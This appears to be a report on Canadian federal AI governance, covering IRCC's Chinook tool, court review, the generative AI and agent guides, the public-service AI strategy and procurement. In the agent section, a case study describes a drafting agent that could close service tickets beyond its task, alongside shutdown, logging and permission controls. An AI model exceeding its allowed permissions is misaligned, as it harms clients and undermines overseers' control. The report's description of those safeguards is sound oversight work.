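IRCC's more controversial tool, Chinook, is much simpler. It has been in use since 2018 and is based on Microsoft Excel. It shows complex application files in simplified views so that officers can work through them faster. IRCC says that Chinook is not an AI system and does not make decisions.

Immigration lawyers and advocates object to how officers use the software. According to Das and colleagues' visa study, critics said that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information without reviewing the full application, and that standard refusal templates produced generic reasons unconnected to the applicant's evidence. If the critics are right, it matters little that a human makes the decision, because an officer who never opens a bank statement cannot give it proper weight, even if the software that left it out is simple.

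Even if both of IRCC's statements are true, they don't exempt Chinook from the directive, which also covers simple tools that only assist an officer's judgment. IRCC could reply that displaying a file more conveniently is clerical work. That is reasonable for a tool that only rearranges the page, but less so for one that selects what the officer sees.

IRCC's better argument is that Chinook was in use before April 2020. The directive therefore applies only if the department has significantly modified the tool since then, for example by extending it to a new type of application. The tool's version history would probably show whether it has, and IRCC could answer its critics by publishing that history along with its reasoning. It could also complete an AIA voluntarily.

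Chinook does not appear by name in the AI Register either. In their register study, Das and colleagues treat this as a serious gap because officers have used the tool for visitor visas, study permits and work permits, though they acknowledge that it might be listed under another name. If IRCC is right that Chinook is not AI, leaving it out is consistent with the register's purpose, but people who rely on the register still won't find one of the best-known software tools in Canadian immigration.

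### The Federal Court

Refused applicants can ask the Federal Court to review an officer's decision, and some have made Chinook part of their case. In *Haghshenas v. Canada*, 2023 FC 464, an applicant refused a work permit argued that Chinook made the decision unfair and unreliable. Justice Henry Brown dismissed the challenge. He accepted that AI had helped assemble the input, a description IRCC rejects, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. In his view, the court had to decide if the process was fair and the result reasonable, whether or not the officer had used AI.

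This approach leaves applicants with a remedy when an officer ignores important evidence or gives reasons that do not make sense. It helps less when the software is at fault. If a summary omitted a document, the officer could still write a plausible refusal, and the applicant would have trouble proving what had appeared on the officer's screen.

The judge relied on the general law of judicial review rather than the directive, so the ruling gave the directive no independent legal force. The ruling also did not rule out a role for the directive in future cases. Canadian courts sometimes consider published government guidelines when they decide what fairness requires. An applicant could also argue that a department had broken its own promise to explain an automated decision. That argument would be easier to make about the triage system, which IRCC has assessed under the directive, than about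 Chinook, where the applicant would first have to show that the directive applied.

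## Generative AI guidance, the federal AI strategy, procurement and influence abroad

The directive doesn't cover an official's use of a chatbot to tidy an email or debug code, because nobody's rights depend on the result. The Secretariat deals with such everyday uses through guidance. Since March 2025 it has also had a strategy for spreading AI across the public service.

### The guide to generative AI

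Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt. On 6 September 2023, the Chief Information Officer sent departments a guide to using it. The covering notice, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), called the guide "preliminary guidance". A second version followed on 20 February 2024. According to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, officials revised the guide after hearing from academics, industry and bargaining agents (the public service unions), and added sections on departments' responsibilities and record-keeping.

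The second version of the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* is still in use, but parts of it are out of date. Its web page changed on 12 August 2026, yet its example of a model with outdated knowledge is ChatGPT-3.5, with training data up to early 2022. The guide also attributes to the directive the "biological brainpower" definition of AI that the Secretariat proposed to drop in 2024. That definition may have survived the 2025 amendments, but the ChatGPT example makes it more likely that nobody has updated the passage.

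The guide has six principles, which form the acronym FASTER:

- Fair: content should not include or amplify bias, and it must meet obligations on human rights, accessibility and procedural fairness. Departments should consult the people a tool will affect before they deploy it.
- Accountable: officials take responsibility for what a tool generates, including its accuracy and legality, and departments monitor its use.
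- Secure: the tool has to suit the security classification of the information that goes into it, and it must protect personal information.
- Transparent: officials identify content they produced with generative AI and tell people when they are dealing with a tool.
- Educated: users learn the tools' strengths and limits, how to write prompts and how to spot weak output.
- Relevant: the tool should meet a real need, and officials should consider its environmental cost and whether something else would do the job better.

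Officials may use generative AI to draft emails and briefing notes, write code or brainstorm during policy work, but not to recommend, make or interpret policy. The Secretariat advises caution when using it for public communications or any assessment of clients.

The guide's firmest rule is that officials must not enter personal information into public tools, since the supplier might keep a copy and the disclosure would be unlawful. They may enter it into a system that the government controls if the right privacy and security measures are in place. The guide is not binding, but this rule restates obligations under the Privacy Act, so officials who ignore it can break the law. Much of the rest is advice, and the Secretariat encourages departments to write their own versions.

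The guide tells staff not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed", which seems to rule out the briefing notes it allows elsewhere. Its nearby advice that officials who cannot confirm the quality of the content should not use it is more workable.

Officials who use a tool should at least disclose the system and version and inform their manager. The Secretariat followed its own advice on disclosure in its one-page summary for staff, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, which carries a notice that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, helped edit it.

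### When a generative tool falls under the directive

The directive applies when an officer deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit uses a language model to summarize the person's file, because the summary may affect how the officer sees the case. It does not apply when the officer uses the same model to summarize an unclassified news article for colleagues. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives both examples in its scope guide.

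The summary of the client's file may also count as new personal information, which the department must protect and keep accurate.

The Secretariat doubts that generative AI is suited to such decisions. Officials may be unable to trace how a model reached its output, which would prevent them from giving the client proper reasons. Similar prompts can also produce different answers, so two applicants with the same facts might get different summaries, one of which omits a key document.

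Suppliers' contracts are another obstacle. According to the guide, OpenAI's terms ruled out decisions about public assistance, employment, and migration and asylum, which are among the main areas where federal departments make decisions about individuals. A department could therefore comply with the directive and still breach its contract.

### AI agents

In May 2026 the Secretariat added guidance on agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or updating records. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four degrees of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest degree, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the next, the system drafts an invitation for approval. A more autonomous system books the meeting itself under delegated permissions, and the most autonomous one monitors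 for changes and reschedules within set limits.

These degrees of autonomy are separate from the directive's impact levels. They describe what the software can do alone, while the AIA scores a system's overall risk, so a tool that only makes suggestions could still reach Level III.

The guide adds two principles to FASTER. Bounded autonomy means an agent has narrow, explicit limits on its data, tools and permissions. Recoverability means staff can pause or stop the agent and return it to a safe state, using a log it cannot alter and a shutdown mechanism outside it. A person should normally confirm any step that sends, publishes, approves or spends something.

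One of the guide's case studies describes an agent that drafts replies to service requests. In some ticketing systems, routing a reply can automatically mark the case as closed, so an agent meant only to draft could close cases before clients have received full service. The guide recommends denying the agent permission to send replies or change a ticket's status, and pausing it if it tries. This is better than relying on an instruction in the prompt, because the limit still holds if the agent misreads its task.

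Officials planning to use an AI agent should determine whether the directive applies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a November paper on the legal control of AI agents, suggests in passing that the directive may cover them. The paper cites the 2023 text, but the directive's broad definition of an automated decision system supports the suggestion. An agent that checks applications and recommends refusals would clearly qualify if it affected real clients, while one that books meetings would not.

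The paper's larger concern is that nobody may be able to tell who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or organization. This is less of a problem within a federal department, because the directive already makes an assistant deputy minister responsible for each covered system. The problem would be harder to solve if a department's agent dealt with agents from companies or other governments.

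### The AI strategy

Ginette Petitpas Taylor, then President of the Treasury Board, launched Canada's first AI strategy for the public service at the University of Waterloo on 4 March 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first-ever Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the federal public service* (2025). The directive had been launched six years earlier to the day. While the directive sets conditions on automation, the strategy encourages departments to find more uses for it. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *The federal government is turning to AI to help it work better* that officials would have to consider AI for every new federal program and policy.

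The full text, the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, also commits the government to making each department identify three areas where AI could solve a business problem. It did not settle who would lead each action. The Secretariat was to confirm the leads, resources and deadlines with departments in the months after publication. A later progress update, from June 2026 at the earliest, gives a better idea of who did what:

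| Priority | Main promises | Main organizations involved | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI capacity | A centre of expertise, shared infrastructure and a "lighthouse" project that other departments could adopt | The Secretariat, Shared Services Canada (the federal IT provider) and the Translation Bureau | The Secretariat acts as a hub, but a formal centre is still to come; the GCtranslate translation tool is in use |
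| Policy, legislation and governance | Common risk frameworks, an AI ethics review board and fewer policy obstacles | The Secretariat | Fourth review of the directive complete; policies and guidance revised |
| Talent and training | A training plan, skills benchmarks and a recruitment plan | The Canada School of Public Service and the Secretariat | More than 15 new or updated AI learning products; over 31,000 employees registered for foundational courses |
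| Engagement, transparency and value | A public register, measures of value and a decision on which AI capabilities to rule out | The Secretariat and individual departments | AI Register launched; consultations on its design held in early 2026 |

GCtranslate, a tool for AI-assisted translation, is the most concrete achievement. After a pilot in seven institutions, the government began rolling it out on 29 April 2026. The rollout is due to reach 43 institutions and about 270,000 users, with full deployment planned by April 2027. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* lists a notice directing institutions to use GCtranslate by default for AI-assisted translation.

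The Government of Canada has also published its *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, which addresses one of the policy gaps in the strategy, the unclear division of work among chief information, data and privacy officers.

The update does not mention the ethics review board, which was to evaluate higher-risk projects at key stages. A body outside the project would then have reviewed it after the department's own assessment and before launch. The update also reports no decision on which AI capabilities the government will rule out. During the 2024 consultations on the strategy, participants wanted to keep AI out of decisions on hiring, criminal justice and eligibility for social services. The directive allows departments to use AI for hiring and benefits if they meet the conditions.

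Other entries are weaker than they look. The update counts Canada's signature of the Council of Europe's AI convention among the first year's achievements, but Canada signed in February 2025, before the strategy was launched. Much of the evidence of value measures activity rather than benefit. At Employment and Social Development Canada, more than 13,000 employees sent over 2 million prompts to an internal chatbot in its first year, or about three prompts per employee each week. These figures show that employees use the chatbot, but not whether it saves them time or how often its answers mislead them.

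The figure for immigration is more substantial. According to the strategy, IRCC's models have sped up processing for more than 7 million routine cases. Even there, the government gives no matching figure for errors or differences between groups of applicants.

### Digital Transformation Canada and the 2026 budget

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new federal organization, Digital Transformation Canada, on 3 September 2026. It brings together Shared Services Canada, the Canadian Digital Service (a team that builds online services) and "selected functions" from the Secretariat and the federal procurement department (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada*, 2026). Its chief executive is Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, and it falls under Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works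 and Procurement.

The announcement does not name the Secretariat's functions, so it is unclear whether the OCIO's work on the directive will move. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*, describes an office that takes over running and buying technology, so the Secretariat could keep making the rules. Governance Matters (2026), in *Implementing AI in Government*, a commentator's newsletter, interprets the change more broadly, as putting digital policy and money in one place, which goes further than the official wording.

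The directive would stay in force if staff moved, because its authority comes from the Treasury Board. The Board would probably have to amend the text if someone other than the Chief Information Officer took over the duties the directive assigns to that post. The greater risk is a conflict of interest, since an organization whose job is to spread AI would also supervise the limits on it. The Secretariat already has a version of this problem, because it wrote the strategy and oversees the directive, but it does not run most of the government's technology. Shared Services Canada runs much of it. *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform* (Boots, 2026), a post by a former member of the Canadian Digital Service, puts Shared Services at about 8,000 people around 2021, compared with about 400 at the OCIO and 100 at the Canadian Digital Service. A small policy team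 might struggle to slow a project that its own organization was building.

The November 2026 budget provided C$1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund and C$17.6 million for a fellowship program to bring in outside experts. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) presented the C$1 billion as money for AI, but the budget wording it quotes is about transformative information technology projects in general, so the share for AI could be much smaller.

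Pringle also reported that the government was on track to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. The directive's human checks depend on officers having time to read files, and officers will have less time if staff numbers fall faster than software reduces the work.

Morrison (2026) reported in *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* that by early December the organization's founding legislation, part of the Budget Implementation Act, had passed only first reading, the formal introduction of a bill. Lightbound's stated priority was simpler access to services, including a single sign-in to replace about 90 different ones. On 3 December, Nichols (2026) reported in *Feds hire Wealthsimple CTO for executive role at Digital Transformation Canada* that Diederik van Liere would leave the financial technology company Wealthsimple to become the new organization's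 chief product and technology officer.

### Buying AI

Federal departments buy many of their AI systems, and the government keeps the AI Source List to help them find suppliers. The Government of Canada calls these suppliers "qualified", which presumably means they have passed some test, but the federal AI strategy calls them "interested", which means only that they have put their names forward.

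Even a demanding test could not replace the AIA, because the risk depends on how a department uses the product. In the earlier example, the supplier was the same whether the language model summarized a news article or a benefit claim. The directive therefore places its duties on the department, whether or not the supplier is on the list.

Shared Services Canada is also giving departments other ways to buy AI. It has set up a framework agreement for generative AI and is working on a marketplace of approved models and tools, which the Government of Canada cautions will need sustained funding. The marketplace could make some safeguards routine if its contracts included the access and testing rights that the directive requires. In the strategy, the government also promised standard wording explaining vendors' role in responsible AI.

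The government now also wants Digital Transformation Canada to use federal purchasing to help Canadian AI companies grow. That may be good economic policy, but it gives officials another reason to go ahead with a purchase when an assessment raises doubts.

### Canadian law outside federal departments

The directive does not bind provinces or private companies. A bank that rejects a loan application with the help of software does not have to complete an AIA, and neither does a provincial welfare office.

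The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated AI in the private sector, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. That left a voluntary code on advanced generative AI, which the government had launched in September 2023 as a stopgap. According to the AI Governance Tracker, a website that follows AI policy, the code has been the main federal mechanism for AI accountability since the bill failed.

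Ordinary law still applies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A customer with a clear loss can win such a case, but the ruling does not give other customers advance notice or explain how a system works.

Parliament is considering a narrower bill, C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Tabled on 15 June 2026, it would replace the privacy rules for private companies. Etemad writes that companies would have to disclose and explain automated decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect". The Privacy Commissioner could directly impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. In July, the federal government opened consultations on AI transparency.

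If the bill passes, private companies will face stronger enforcement than federal departments do under the directive. An independent regulator could fine a company for failing to explain an automated decision, while a department that failed to explain one would answer to the ministers on the Treasury Board.

### Influence abroad

The clearest case of copying is in the United States, where the federal Chief Information Officers Council adapted the Canadian questionnaire into its own assessment tool. The open source code made this easy. In Canada, the directive also imposes duties, such as peer review or a human final decision at the higher impact levels. A US agency does not take on these duties by filling in a similar questionnaire.

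International listings are weaker evidence of influence. The OECD includes the generative AI guide in its database of AI policies, but it also lists SOPHOS, a language-learning tool for Canadian diplomats. A listing makes a policy easier for other governments to find, but does not mean that any of them has adopted it or that the OECD has judged it a success.

Canada has had more direct influence on shared principles. It led the writing of the original AI principles of the Digital Nations, the group formerly known as the D9, which endorsed an updated version in November 2023. The updated principles include publishing impact assessments and giving people a chance to contest automated decisions, both of which resemble parts of the directive. Given Canada's role, the resemblance is not independent support for its approach. Endorsing the principles also does not commit a country to scoring its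 systems.

Canada's more recent work with other governments has focused on AI adoption. During its 2025 presidency of the G7, it created a network of officials responsible for AI adoption and a directory of shareable government tools. It also ran a competition that awarded C$10,000 to each of seven proposed solutions to public sector problems.

Canada followed other governments on public AI registers. In its AI strategy, the government cites registers in the Netherlands, Scotland and several cities, along with US federal inventories of AI uses, as precedents for its own.

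The European Union's AI Act differs from the Canadian directive most clearly in that it prohibits certain AI practices outright, and it provides for an annual review of the list of banned practices. The directive sets conditions instead. A ban is clumsier because it can block a harmless use that fits the definition, but it settles some questions before a department has invested in a project.
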